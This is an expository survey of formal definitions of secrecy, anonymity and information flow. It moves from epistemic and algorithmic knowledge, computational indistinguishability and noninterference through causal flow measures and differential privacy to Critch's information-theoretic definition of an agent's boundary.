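Hughes and Shmatikov, in *Information Hiding, Anonymity and Privacy*, start from the function that assigns each action to its performer, and describe what L knows about this function. Their description has three parts, which for Heron's posts are:

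- *the graph:* which employees L thinks could have written each post;
- *the image:* which employees L knows wrote at least one post;
- *the kernel:* which posts L knows have the same author.

Anonymity limits what L knows about the graph, and unlinkability limits what it knows about the kernel. Heron shows that an analyst can't check the two separately. The times when people were online leave four possible authors for each post in the graph, and what L knows about the kernel rules out all of them except Dan. Halpern and O'Neill show that conditions on the graph correspond to their possibilistic definitions, but they doubt that the graph-and-kernel approach can easily accommodate probability.

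Hughes and Shmatikov also show that anonymity and privacy are independent. Tsukada, Mano and colleagues, who build on Halpern and O'Neill's definitions, describe anonymity as hiding who performed an action, and privacy as hiding what a given agent did. In a unanimous election, for example, L may be unable to tell who filled in any given ballot, yet it knows how everyone voted.

Other programs can check probabilities or knowledge directly. In 2002, Shmatikov modelled Crowds with PRISM, which calculates the probabilities of events in a random process, and showed how the sender's protection changes as the crowd grows. Van der Meyden and Su (2004) verified the dining cryptographers' protocol with formulas much like those above about what each diner knows. Halpern and O'Neill call this a promising first step, but say that checking formulas about knowledge seems intractable for large problems.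 They add that anonymity systems used in practice mostly rely on mixes and rerouted messages, which are more complicated to analyse than the dining cryptographers' protocol.

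## What if the observer cannot work out everything its evidence implies?

Logical omniscience, the assumption that L knows every consequence of what it sees, makes almost all modern encryption count as a leak.

Suppose H uses a friend's public key to send a secret number m between 0 and 32. In a toy version of RSA, the public key is the pair (33, 3), and H sends the remainder when m³ is divided by 33. If m = 7, then m³ = 343 and H sends 13. The friend can decrypt this because no other number from 0 to 32 gives 13. But for the same reason, if L sees the key and the 13, then m = 7 at every point in L's information set, so L knows m.

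The friend decrypts efficiently by using the factors of 33, 3 and 11. Anyone can factor 33, but real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, and RSA relies on nobody being able to factor them. Key size makes no difference to the definition, because even a huge key leaves only one possible m.

The masked bit is different because the mask is as long as the message and L has no information about it. A short shared key isn't enough, because with a 128-bit key and a 1,000-bit message, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages fit a given ciphertext, and L can rule out the rest.

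Assuming logical omniscience can also hide a leak. The number 33 determines its factors, so an ideal observer who has seen the public key already knows them. If the friend then publishes the factors, L learns nothing new by these definitions, although in practice anyone can now read H's message. So an analyst can't show that encryption protects m by allowing L to know whatever the public key and ciphertext imply, because that includes m.

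*Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013) describes a simple repair that replaces every ciphertext L can't open with a blank in L's local state. L then can't tell apart two points that differ only in what those ciphertexts contain. But if H sends the same ciphertext twice, a real observer may notice the repetition, which identical blanks would hide. Giving each distinct ciphertext its own blank fixes this. The model still assumes that L can do nothing with a ciphertext it can't open except recognize repeats.

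### Knowing what one can compute

Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, instead give each agent a *knowledge algorithm*. It takes a fact φ and the agent's local state, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that it lacks the resources to decide. L has *algorithmic knowledge* of φ, written X_L φ, when

A_L(φ, L's local state) = "Yes".

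This definition allows the algorithm to give wrong answers. An algorithm is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only when K_L φ is true and "No" only when K_L φ is false. If the algorithm is sound, X_L φ implies K_L φ, but L may know φ in the ideal sense without being able to compute it.

For attackers with limited computing power, Halpern and O'Neill suggest requiring only that L have no algorithmic knowledge of the protected facts. *Privacy by Design* (2014) also uses both operators, and X stands for the knowledge that an agent "can actually build".

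The standard attacker in this field is the Dolev–Yao observer, who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it has, but can't break encryption. To decide whether L has a message m, its algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the keys L had at the beginning.
2. Open everything these keys can open, add any keys found inside, and repeat until no new keys appear.
3. Return "Yes" if m is among the contents, and "?" otherwise.

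Suppose L intercepts m encrypted with key k2, and k2 encrypted with key k1. If L has k1, the algorithm finds k2 and then m. If L has neither key, the algorithm returns "?", and m is secret in the algorithmic sense. In Halpern and Pucella's model, K_L (L has m) is true in both cases, because a ciphertext can contain only one message.

Other algorithms can give different results for the same messages. Suppose a server sends Alice a random number, and she proves who she is by returning it encrypted with her password. A Dolev–Yao observer who overhears both messages can't find the password. But an observer who can guess passwords will encrypt the number with each likely password until the result matches Alice's reply. Halpern and Pucella write a knowledge algorithm for this observer too, based on work by Gavin Lowe.

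Halpern and Pucella also consider a protocol in which an agent sends its key one bit at a time. The Dolev–Yao algorithm misses this leak. Adding a rule that lets L join bits into keys would make L too powerful, because it could build every possible key once it had received a 0 and a 1. Halpern and Pucella instead give L an algorithm that recognizes when it has received all the bits of the key.

The definition of X_L does not restrict L's algorithm. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that, for any finite list of facts, there is a model in which an agent has algorithmic knowledge of exactly those facts. A proof of ¬X_L φ therefore shows only that one particular algorithm fails to find φ.

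Halpern and Pucella's framework can also include a whole class of observers, such as one for every polynomial-time algorithm. But no ciphertext is secret from every algorithm in that class. For example, one algorithm has "13 means 7" written into it, and returns "Yes" to "m = 7" when given the key (33, 3) and the ciphertext 13. This algorithm is fast, and its answer is always right. A similar algorithm exists for any ciphertext under any key, although nobody could write it without knowing the message. A useful definition has to fix the algorithm first, and then base secrecy on how often it succeeds when the keys are random.

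### What no efficient test can tell apart

Cryptographers do this with *computational indistinguishability*. Let V(x, n) be what L sees when the secret is x and the key has length n. It is random, because generating keys and encrypting both involve random choices. Two secrets x and y are computationally indistinguishable to L when, for every polynomial-time test T, which may itself toss coins, the difference

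|P(T accepts V(x, n)) − P(T accepts V(y, n))|

is *negligible*. This means that, as n grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such bound.

This relaxes Halpern and O'Neill's condition that L obtain no evidence, which requires each observation to have exactly the same probability under x and y. Here the probabilities may differ greatly, as long as no efficient test can detect more than a negligible difference.

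The RSA scheme above fails this condition no matter how large the key is. To find out whether m is 7 or 8, L encrypts both numbers with the public key, gets 13 and 17, and compares them with what H sent. Pucella distinguishes *one-way security*, which means recovering an unknown message is hard, from the stronger *semantic security*. A scheme is semantically secure if seeing the ciphertext does not help L efficiently compute anything about the message. Semantic security is equivalent to requiring that any two messages be computationally indistinguishable.

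Encryption must therefore be random, so that L can't check a guess by encrypting it. Goldwasser and Micali published such a scheme in 1982. In a toy version, the public key is (33, 8), and H picks a random number r that shares no factor with 33. To send the bit 0, H sends the remainder when r² is divided by 33. To send 1, H uses 8r² instead of r².

| Bit | Possible ciphertexts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 16, 25, 31 |
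| 1 | 2, 8, 17, 29, 32 |

The two lists have no number in common, so an ideal observer always knows the bit. The friend can read it using the secret factor 3, because dividing by 3 leaves remainder 1 for every number in the first list and remainder 2 for every number in the second. With a large key, the lists are far too long to write out, and the scheme relies on no efficient method being able to tell which list a number is in without the factors. If L encrypts 0, the result will almost certainly differ from the number H sent, whichever bit H chose.

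The claim that no efficient way exists is an assumption, because nobody has proved that any public-key scheme meets the condition. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Proving that the masked bit is secret requires no such assumption.

Zero-knowledge proofs use a similar idea. One party can convince another, called the verifier, that a number N is the product of two primes without revealing the primes. The verifier learns nothing else if it could have produced the whole conversation by itself in polynomial time. The operator K can't express the secrecy of the primes, because an ideal verifier knows them as soon as it sees N.

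A polynomial-time computation can take years, so a conversation might save the verifier all that work and still count as revealing nothing. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) describes a stricter version, *precise zero knowledge*. If the verifier can learn something in a given time after the conversation, this version limits how much longer it would need to learn the same thing on its own.

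Pucella sees a clear epistemic idea in these definitions, but thought in 2013 that logics of knowledge for agents with limited resources were too immature to express it.

### What the secret-holder thinks the observer knows

An observer may also know less about the system than the definitions assume, or know things the analyst hasn't considered. A system that decides what to reveal therefore has to estimate what the observer knows.

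A database with *controlled query evaluation* keeps a log of what it has told a user, starting with what it assumes the user already knows, and refuses to answer when the answer would reveal a secret. In an example from Biskup and Tadros's *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation*, the user must never know that a is true, or that b is true. The user first asks whether at least one of them is true, and then asks about a.

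| True in the database | "a or b?" | "a?" |
|---|---|---|
| both | yes | refuses |
| only a | yes | refuses |
| only b | yes | refuses |
| neither | no | no |

If only b is true, answering "no" to the second question would reveal b. It would also make refusals informative, because the database would then refuse only when a is true.

To describe this requirement, Biskup and Tadros define *policy-based secrecy*. At each point, a policy lists sets of H's states, and L must consider possible at least one state from each set. The database needs two sets, the states where a is false and the states where b is false. Total f-secrecy is the special case where each set contains the states that give f a particular value, and C-secrecy is the case where each set contains a single state. Neither can express the database's policy, because its two sets overlap and each contains more than one state.

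Policy-based secrecy is more flexible about what to protect, but it still assumes an ideal observer who knows the system. Biskup and Tadros suggest algorithmic knowledge as an alternative. The database's guarantee also depends on its estimate of what the user already knows. If the user has learned elsewhere that b is false, the answer "yes" to the first question reveals a.

*Agent-based Epistemic Secrecy*, a 2012 workshop paper by Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner, defines secrecy entirely from H's point of view. H has a *view* of each other agent, which is what H thinks that agent believes. A secret consists of a fact φ, an agent L, and a way of drawing conclusions. H's state is *safe* if, for every secret, φ does not follow from H's view of L when L reasons in that way. H preserves secrecy if, starting from a safe state, it never acts in a way that leads to an unsafe one.

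In their example, Alfred is hiding an affair with his colleague Carla from his wife, Beatriz. He is also hiding from Carla that he has children. He isn't sure whether Beatriz overheard a revealing phone call. For the affair, he uses a *credulous* test, which his state fails if Beatriz would know about the affair in at least one situation he thinks possible. For the children, he uses a weaker *skeptical* test, which his state fails only if Carla would know about them in every situation he thinks possible.

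The ordinary knowledge operator can express these tests if H knows the system and H's view of L contains every local state that L might have. A state passes the credulous test when K_H ¬K_L φ is true, so H must know that L doesn't know φ. It passes the skeptical test when P_H ¬K_L φ is true, so H need only consider it possible that L doesn't know φ.

Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner prove that their definition is equivalent to policy-based secrecy when H knows L's exact local state. They conclude that the older definitions require H to have complete information about L, so two agents could not keep secrets from each other. This conclusion seems too strong. In the masked bit, H sees neither k nor l, but h is secret at every point, so H knows that it is secret. In general, ¬K_L φ is true at every point exactly when K_H ¬K_L φ is. So if H knows the system, passing the credulous test at every point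 is equivalent to ordinary secrecy for φ, even if H doesn't know L's exact state.

The definitions differ when H is wrong about L. Suppose H thinks L sees only l, but L has also seen k. H estimates that its state is safe, although L knows h. The agent-based definition concerns whether H behaved carefully given its beliefs, which is useful for programming an agent that has to decide what to say.

Using beliefs also lets H guard against false conclusions. Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner imagine a man who is not having an affair and does not want his jealous wife to believe that he is. No definition based on K_L can express this, because L can't know something false.

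### Observers who improve

An estimate of L's abilities that is right when H sends a message can become wrong later. L's algorithm may return "?" for a stored ciphertext today and "Yes" in ten years, even if L has seen nothing new. To allow for this, an analyst can put the algorithm in L's local state and include runs in which L later gets a better one.

Pucella describes how old messages can endanger new ones. A server sends Alice and Betty encrypted messages containing a key for one conversation, and an attacker records the messages. After months of work, the attacker finds the key. The next time Alice asks the server for a key, the attacker blocks her request and resends the old messages. Alice and Betty then reuse the old key, so the attacker can read their new conversation.

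Alice and Betty can prevent this by each sending the server a fresh random number, which the server must include in its encrypted reply. They then reject the old messages because the numbers don't match. But the attacker can still decrypt the original conversation if it kept a recording.

H should therefore choose an encryption scheme according to how long the message must stay secret. Suppose breaking a key takes 1,000 years on today's computers, and computers double in speed every two years. If L stores the ciphertext and buys a new computer in 20 years, the new computer can break the key in about one year.

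## When do causal flow and gain in knowledge come apart?

Most of the definitions so far limit what L can learn. Noninterference instead limits causal flow from H to L. One variable flows into another if changing the first by outside intervention would change the second. In simple systems, limiting knowledge and limiting flow are equivalent.

### Where they agree

As we saw, nondeducibility and noninterference are equivalent in a deterministic system with one high user, H, and one low user, L. A simple case shows why. H enters a secret h, L enters x, and L sees x and an output F(h, x). If every combination of h and x can occur, L can rule out another secret h′ exactly when F(h′, x) differs from F(h, x), that is, when changing h to h′ would change what L sees.

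This argument holds only if L sees every input except the secret. If a hidden input k also affects the output, h′ might have produced the same output with a different k. Every combination of inputs must also be possible. If h′ never occurs with x, L can rule out h′ from x alone, even if the output does not depend on the secret.

### A change that L cannot read

The masked bit has a hidden input, k. Changing h in any single run flips l, but L learns nothing about h.

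However, this difference shows up only if k stays fixed. An experimenter could set h to 0 in a thousand runs and to 1 in another thousand, with the system tossing a fair coin for k each time. Then l would be 1 in about half the runs of each group, because changing h doesn't change the distribution of l.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define a measure of flow that can give either answer. Write p(l | do(h)) for the probability of l when someone sets h by intervention, a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The information flow from h to l is

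I(h → l) = Σ p(h) p(l | do(h)) log₂ [p(l | do(h)) / p*(l)],

where the sum runs over all values of h and l, and p*(l) is the average of p(l | do(h)) over the values of h. This is the mutual information between h and l in an experiment that picks h at random. To hold k fixed, we set k by intervention as well, calculate the flow for each value of k, and take the average.

For the masked bit, when k is not fixed, p(l | do(h)) and p*(l) are both always 1/2, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 and the flow is 0 bits. When k is fixed at 0, l always equals h, so p(l | do(h)) is 1 for the value of l that occurs, while p*(l) is still 1/2. The logarithm is then log₂ 2, and the flow is 1 bit. Fixing k at 1 also gives a flow of 1 bit.

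The next table gives both flows for four versions of the system, along with the mutual information between h and l, which measures how much L learns. In each version, h is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Mask | Flow, k left alone | Flow, k fixed | What L learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair coin | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0 with probability 0.99 | 0.92 bits | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| always 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
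| copy of h | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The flow with k left alone always equals what L learns, because nothing in these systems influences h, so setting h to a value has the same consequences for l as finding that h has that value. If nothing influences a secret, this flow is zero exactly when probabilistic secrecy holds.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) treats the flow with nothing held fixed as the total effect of one variable on another, and the flow with other variables fixed as a "controlled direct effect". In the last row of the table, h affects l both directly and through k, and the two effects cancel. Ay and Polani give a similar example and point out that fixing a variable can increase a flow of information, unlike a flow of water.

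Even the measure with k fixed can miss a connection. Suppose that h copies k instead of k copying h. Fixing k now fixes h too, so the flow is 0 bits, and it is also 0 if k is left alone. Yet without the connection from h, l would not always be 0. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) raise this objection in *Quantifying causal influences* and propose cutting the connection instead. They replace the XOR gate's input from h with an independent random bit that has the same distribution, and measure how far the joint distribution of all the variables moves, which is 1 bit in this example. *Towards Definition of Higher Order Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) suggests describing XOR with a joint "hyperlink" from the pair of inputs to the output, and no causal link from either input alone.

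An engineer who wants to know which wires matter should use a measure that detects the connection from h. For secrecy, it seems better not to fix k, provided that L has no access to k. If k is a fair, independent mask and L can also see it, L learns the whole bit, and the flow measured with k fixed is correct.

### Interference as an effect

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that interference is a causal effect in Pearl's sense. They show that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of L's inputs, setting H's inputs to one sequence rather than another changes the probabilities of L's outputs. The proof describes the system by equations with a variable for each input and output at each moment, so giving the system an input is the same as setting a variable by intervention.

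The theorem holds L's inputs fixed but not the system's own random choices. The masked bit therefore involves interference if L supplies k, but not if the system chooses k at random.

Tschantz and colleagues wanted to find out how websites use data about their visitors. An outsider can supply some inputs to Google and watch some outputs, but can't read its code or return it to an earlier state. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no test with only this access can be completely reliable, even for a deterministic system. If a test reports interference based on certain outputs, it would wrongly report interference for a system that produces those same outputs whatever its inputs. A test that reports noninterference can also be wrong, because the system might respond differently to an input that nobody tried.

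Medical researchers face the same difficulty. They can't both treat a mouse and leave it untreated, so they treat a random half of a large group and compare the two halves. Tschantz and colleagues do this with web browsers. In one experiment, they started ten fresh browsers and randomly chose five to visit websites about cars while the other five waited. All ten then collected text ads that Google served on the Times of India's website, up to 50 each.

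The researchers counted ads containing words such as "bmw" and "limo", and subtracted the second group's total from the first's. They then calculated the same difference for each of the 252 ways of dividing the ten browsers into two groups of five. If browsing had no effect, the actual division would be no more likely than any other to give the largest difference, so it would rank first alone in only about 0.4 percent of experiments. In 20 repetitions it did so 13 times, and the result was significant at the 5 percent level in 18.

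When neither group had browsed for cars, one result in 20 was significant, as expected by chance. With the more familiar chi-squared test, 12 of the 20 were significant. That test assumes that each ad is independent of the others, but Google seemed to show each browser similar ads for a while and then switch.

The experiment shows an effect in Google and its advertisers together. Google might have passed the browsing history to an advertiser, who then placed different ads. The method also cannot prove that a system has no interference. It would detect no interference in the masked-bit example, because the two groups would see the same distribution of outputs.

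### The audit file

L gains knowledge of a secret without causal flow from it when L's view and the secret have a common cause. McLean describes a system that copies everything L writes into a high-level audit file. The system writes to the audit file first so that L cannot crash it before the copy is made. Suppose L submits a random bit x, which the program keeps in its own memory until it has made both copies.

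| Time | L's input | Audit file (high) | L's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | empty | empty |
| 1 | none | x | empty |
| 2 | none | x | x |

L knows what the audit file contains, so nondeducibility fails if the file is the secret. But the file has no effect on L. If someone changed it at time 1, L's file would still receive x at time 2. (This assumes that the program makes the copies in order without checking the first. If it refused to continue when the audit file was wrong, changing the file would affect L.)

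Merely taking time into account does not solve the problem. McLean first considers a condition that compares each state with the one before it. If L_t and H_t are the values of all low and high objects at time t, the condition is

p(L_t | H_{t−1}, L_{t−1}) = p(L_t | L_{t−1}).

At time 1, the low objects contain no information about x. The probability that L's file will contain 1 at time 2 is therefore 1/2 given the low objects alone, but 1 if we also know that the audit file contains 1. Under the condition, this difference wrongly counts as a leak.

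McLean's *flow model* uses complete histories instead. It requires that

p(L_t | all earlier high and low values) = p(L_t | all earlier low values).

L's input at time 0 is now among the earlier low values, and it already determines what L's file will contain. The audit file adds no information, so the system passes.

The flow model can also allow encryption if the analyst treats it as random noise, although encryption fails the original noninterference condition. In the masked-bit example, knowing h doesn't help anyone predict l if k is hidden and fair.

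McLean concludes from the audit file example that a breach needs both a statistical dependence and a causal one. He does not claim that the flow model always separates the two, and it fails to do so if his example is changed slightly. Suppose the system draws x at random as a session number for L, then writes it to the audit file and shows it to L. No earlier low value determines x, so the audit file helps predict what L will see, and the flow model reports a leak even though changing the file would have no effect on L.

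However, an analyst who applies McLean's conclusion only to the protected file can wrongly excuse a leak. Suppose a laboratory sends a test result both to H's medical file and, by mistake, to L's printer. Changing the medical file wouldn't change the printout, but L still learns H's diagnosis. The analyst will find a causal flow to L only if they also treat the test result itself as protected.

McLean describes a similar case involving cryptographic keys. A program turns a low-level number, called a seed, into a secret key for H, and also sends the key to L. There is no high-level input, so the system satisfies noninterference even though L receives H's key. An ideal observer who knew the program could have computed the key from the seed, but a real one might not be able to. McLean solves this by treating the program as a high-level input, so that L's output depends on a high-level input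 and the system fails noninterference, as it should.

### The same runs with different causes

Two systems can have the same runs even though information flows in only one of them. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, H and L each hold a bit, and the bits differ at the start.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | L: 0, H: 1 | L: 1, H: 0 | L: 0, H: 1 |
| Run 2 | L: 1, H: 0 | L: 0, H: 1 | L: 1, H: 0 |

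Each agent might be copying the other's last bit, or each might be reversing its own. The runs are the same in both cases, and L always knows H's bit because it is the opposite of L's own. Changing H's bit at time 0 of run 1 from 1 to 0 would change L's next bit from 1 to 0 if the agents copy each other, but would leave it at 1 if they reverse their own bits. With L's own earlier bits fixed, the flow from H to L is 1 bit when the agents copy each other and 0 when they reverse their own bits.

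No definition that depends only on the runs and their probabilities can distinguish these systems, including all of Halpern and O'Neill's definitions. An analyst could add runs in which the two bits start out equal, so that every combination occurs at time 0. An observer who copied H's bit would then learn something that an observer who reversed its own bit would not. But if those runs can't happen, adding them hides what L knows, as with the jammed mask.

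### A survey and someone who took no part

Suppose an insurer knows that Sam smokes. It thinks a smoker's risk of lung cancer is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, so it puts Sam's risk at 10 percent. A medical survey then finds that the risk is 15 percent, and the insurer raises Sam's premium. The insurer has learned something about Sam's health, but nothing flowed from Sam to the survey, since he took no part in it. The survey's results and Sam's risk have a common cause, which is the effect of smoke on lungs.

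*Differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics about people, permits this. Let A be a randomized algorithm that takes a list of data points, one for each person, and produces an output. A satisfies ε-differential privacy when, for any two lists d and d′ that differ in one person's data point, and every output o,

P(A(d) = o) ≤ e^ε × P(A(d′) = o).

A data point can be blank, so the condition limits the effect of adding or removing one person's data as well as changing it. If ε is 0.1, any of these changes multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. If ε is 0, the data can have no effect, and the condition is the same as noninterference. The cosmic-ray system, where seeing a word multiplied the odds in its favour by 99,001, satisfies the condition only if ε is at least about 11.5, which gives very little protection.

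One way to meet the condition is to count the people who have a disease and add random noise whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. Changing one person's data changes the count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published number by at most the same factor. In a large survey the noise is small compared with the count, so the insurer still learns about smoking.

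Researchers have disagreed about whether differential privacy implicitly assumes that people's data are independent. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) trace the disagreement to confusing association with causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. To simplify, suppose that they always have the same status and report it truthfully, and that ε is 0.1.

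| Comparison | Data points that differ | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes Ada's data point | Ada's | 1.11 |
| We learn that Ada's data point is positive, not negative | Ada's and Byron's | 1.22 |
| Someone changes Ada's genes before Byron's birth | Ada's and Byron's | 1.22 |

The guaranteed limit of 1.11 holds only for the first comparison. If a hundred relatives all had the same status and took part, the factor for learning one data point could reach e^10, or about 22,000. The survey could then reveal the family's status almost with certainty, even though no single person's answer had much effect.

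Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the effect of setting any one data point by intervention, whatever the population and even if the data points are not independent. The corresponding limit on association follows only with a further assumption, such as that the data points are independent or that the observer already knows all the others.

The phrase "whatever the population" matters because the combination of reports that reveals a violation may never occur in a particular population. Suppose that two people can each report 0, 1 or 2, but nobody in the population ever reports 2. An algorithm outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability unless both people report 2, in which case it always outputs 0. This violates differential privacy, since changing one report when both are 2 raises the probability of outputting 1 from 0 to 1/2. But an experimenter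 who changes only one person's report in this population will never see the effect.

The computer scientist Frank McSherry distinguishes secrets *about* you from secrets *from* you. Differential privacy protects only what comes from you. Sam, a smoker, can decide whether to answer a survey, but he can't stop other smokers from answering it. The survey would be of little use if it taught nobody anything about people like him.

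Differential privacy can also be stated in terms of belief. Kasiviswanathan and Smith, whose work Tschantz and colleagues discuss, compare what an observer believes after seeing the output with what it would have believed if one person's data had been different. This difference is small even when the observer has learned a great deal from the survey. Sam's data point is blank, so the difference is zero if it stays blank and small if we replace it with his medical record. Probabilistic secrecy instead compares L's beliefs before and after the survey, so the insurer's discovery counts as a leak.

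### Who caused the leak?

Causal definitions can also express who was responsible for a release of information. *Security Properties as Nested Causal Statements* (Soloviev and Halpern, 2021) uses Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation. Roughly, one fact causes another in a run if both are true and the second would have been false if the first had been different, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values. By this definition, the value of h causes the value of l in every run of the masked bit.

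Soloviev and Halpern apply the definition to causal relationships themselves. In one example, an official is allowed to tell the press that the government has been in contact with aliens, but does so only if somebody pays a bribe. Let S = 1 if there was contact, B = 1 if somebody paid, and P = 1 if the newspapers report it. P equals S if B = 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all three are 1.

The contact causes the report, which is acceptable because the official may release this secret. Paying money to somebody is not always wrong either. The problem is that

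B causes (S causes P).

The contact would not have led to a report without the bribe. Security researchers rule this out with a condition called *robust declassification*, which requires that no untrusted person can decide whether a secret is released.

The public learns the same thing from an honest release as from a bribed one. A C-secrecy policy could forbid the release on every run with a bribe, but that would also forbid a release by an official who took the money and would have published anyway. The bribe did not cause that release, though the official may still deserve punishment for taking it.

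A trusted cause can make a flow acceptable in the same way. Alice, who is repairing Bob's computer, changes the background to her favourite of two possible colours. Bob could have objected but didn't. If an objection would have made her keep the default, her taste affected the result only because Bob allowed it. If an objection would have made her spitefully choose the other colour, her taste would have determined the result either way, so Bob's silence did not authorize anything.

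In the spiteful case, the colour depends on Alice's taste and Bob's answer in the same way that l depends on h and k in the masked bit. Neither value of k stops h from affecting l. If l were h AND k, setting k to 0 would block that effect. Nested causal statements therefore distinguish a mask, which only hides a flow, from a gate that can block it.

### Which one matters?

The table gives the strongest argument on each side for the main cases. "Flow" means that changing the secret would change what L sees if everything the secret doesn't affect were held fixed.

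| Case | Flow? | Does L learn? | Why it might be a breach | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked bit | yes | no | anyone who later obtains k can read h | L cannot use what it cannot read |
| Audit file | no | yes | L knows what a secret file contains | the contents came from L |
| Misdirected test result, with H's file as the secret | no | yes | L knows H's diagnosis | the file itself did not leak |
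| Sam and the survey | no | yes | Sam pays a higher premium | he would pay it whether or not he took part |
| Bribed official | yes | yes | an outsider controlled the release | the official was allowed to release the secret |

The test result is the strongest case for judging by knowledge. H is harmed because L knows the diagnosis, whichever copy L read. Judging by knowledge also explains why encryption is useful, whereas a rule against every flow, with the mask held fixed, would forbid sending even a perfectly encrypted message.

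The argument for judging by flow is strongest in Sam's case, because limiting what others may learn about him would restrict people he has no claim over. A limit on flow also does not depend on what the observer already knows or how people's data are related, which a system's designer often can't find out.

An observer can also misuse a secret that it already knows. Suppose an employer knows which applicants have a certain illness and rejects them for it. The decision depends on the secret, but the employer learns nothing. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, call protection against such decisions *use privacy*, and protection against an observer gaining knowledge *inferential privacy*. Neither implies the other. An employer might know about the illness and ignore it, so that use privacy holds even though the employer knows the secret.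 Or a decision might depend on the illness through a rule known only inside the company, so that an outsider who sees the decision learns nothing about it.

The unknown rule acts like a mask, since the same decision could mean opposite things under different rules. But a fixed rule, unlike a mask that changes each time, becomes easier to work out with each decision about an applicant whose health an outsider already knows. Once the outsider knows the rule, each further decision can reveal something about another applicant.

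## Is an agent's boundary violated when something flows out or when something is learned?

The choice between flow and knowledge also arises in AI safety. Some researchers want to define the boundary of an agent, such as a person, a company or a cell, so that engineers can build AI systems that respect it. Critch (2022) defines the boundary in terms of flow in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*.

### Four parts of the world

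At each time t, Critch divides the state of the world into four parts:

- V, the *viscera*: the inside of the agent, such as a person's thoughts;
- A, the *active boundary*: features of the boundary that mainly the viscera control, such as speech and movement;
- P, the *passive boundary*: features of the boundary that mainly the environment controls, such as the light reaching the eyes;
- E, the *environment*: everything else.

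Ideally, influence leaves the agent only through A and enters only through P. Two quantities measure how far a real agent departs from this:

exfiltration = I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

infiltration = I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the *conditional mutual information*, the average number of bits that someone who already knows Z learns about Y from X. Exfiltration is therefore the information that the next state of the outside world provides about the viscera, beyond what the present boundary and environment already provide. Infiltration is defined the same way, with V and E exchanged, and A and P exchanged. Exfiltration is positive if a scanner reads someone's thoughts through her skull, and infiltration is positive if a virus gets into her cells without passing through her senses.

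Critch combines the values for different times by taking an average or a maximum. If 1 bit leaks once in 1,000 steps, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. If 1 bit leaks at every step, the maximum is still 1 bit, though the total leak can be 1,000 times as large. An analyst who cares about the total should add the values instead.

When infiltration is zero, a rule that looks only at V, A and P can predict the agent's next thoughts and actions as well as one that also looks at E. Critch calls this a decision rule, and describes a living system as one whose decisions keep its boundary intact and its decision rule accurate. He hopes the definition will help with eight problems in AI safety:

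- *containment:* confining an AI system to a few permitted output channels;
- *corrigibility:* building a system that cooperates when its makers correct it;
- *mild optimization:* building a system that does not optimize more than it has to;
- *impact regularization:* penalizing harmful side effects;
- *counterfactuals:* defining what would have happened if the system had chosen differently;
- *mesa-optimizers:* trained models that are themselves optimizers, perhaps for the wrong goal;
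- *preference plasticity:* deciding what a system should aim for when human preferences change;
- *unscoped consequentialism:* systems that judge actions by their results alone, which makes them hard to contain or correct.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, argues that boundaries are a better basis for this work than preferences, because people can often check a boundary by counting bits of mutual information but can only infer preferences from behaviour. He also says that this kind of boundary can express a person's privacy.

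### Three cases with one bit

To test the claim about privacy, suppose V contains a fair random bit v, and an observer L is somewhere in the environment.

| Case | What happens | Exfiltration | What L learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open action | A holds a copy of v, which passes from A to E, where L sees it | 0 bits | v |
| Masked leak | v XOR k passes straight from V to E, which already holds k; L sees only the result | 1 bit | nothing about v |
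| Old copy | E already holds a copy of v, which L can see | 0 bits | v |

In the first case, anyone who knows A already knows v, so the next state of E reveals nothing more. In the second, anyone who knows all of E knows k, and can work out v from v XOR k. In the third, anyone who knows E already knows v.

Exfiltration measures what an observer learns when it already knows everything outside the viscera. In the masked leak, this observer learns more than L does because it has a mask that L lacks. In the other two cases, it already knows everything it could learn.

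Whether an analyst can trace an old copy of v in E depends on how it got there. If v leaked directly from V, exfiltration was 1 bit at that earlier step. If v left through A, or if V and E both received it from a common source, exfiltration may have been zero throughout. Exfiltration can also fall to zero while a direct channel from V to E stays open. Suppose a wire carries v to E at every step, v never changes, and E keeps what it receives. Exfiltration is then 1 bit at the first step and zero at every later step.

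James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, explain how conditional measures behave by dividing the information that two inputs give about an output into what both give redundantly (R), what each gives uniquely (U₁ and U₂), and what only the two together give (S). The first input alone gives R + U₁. Once we know the second input, the first gives U₁ + S. Conditioning on the second input therefore removes R and adds S.

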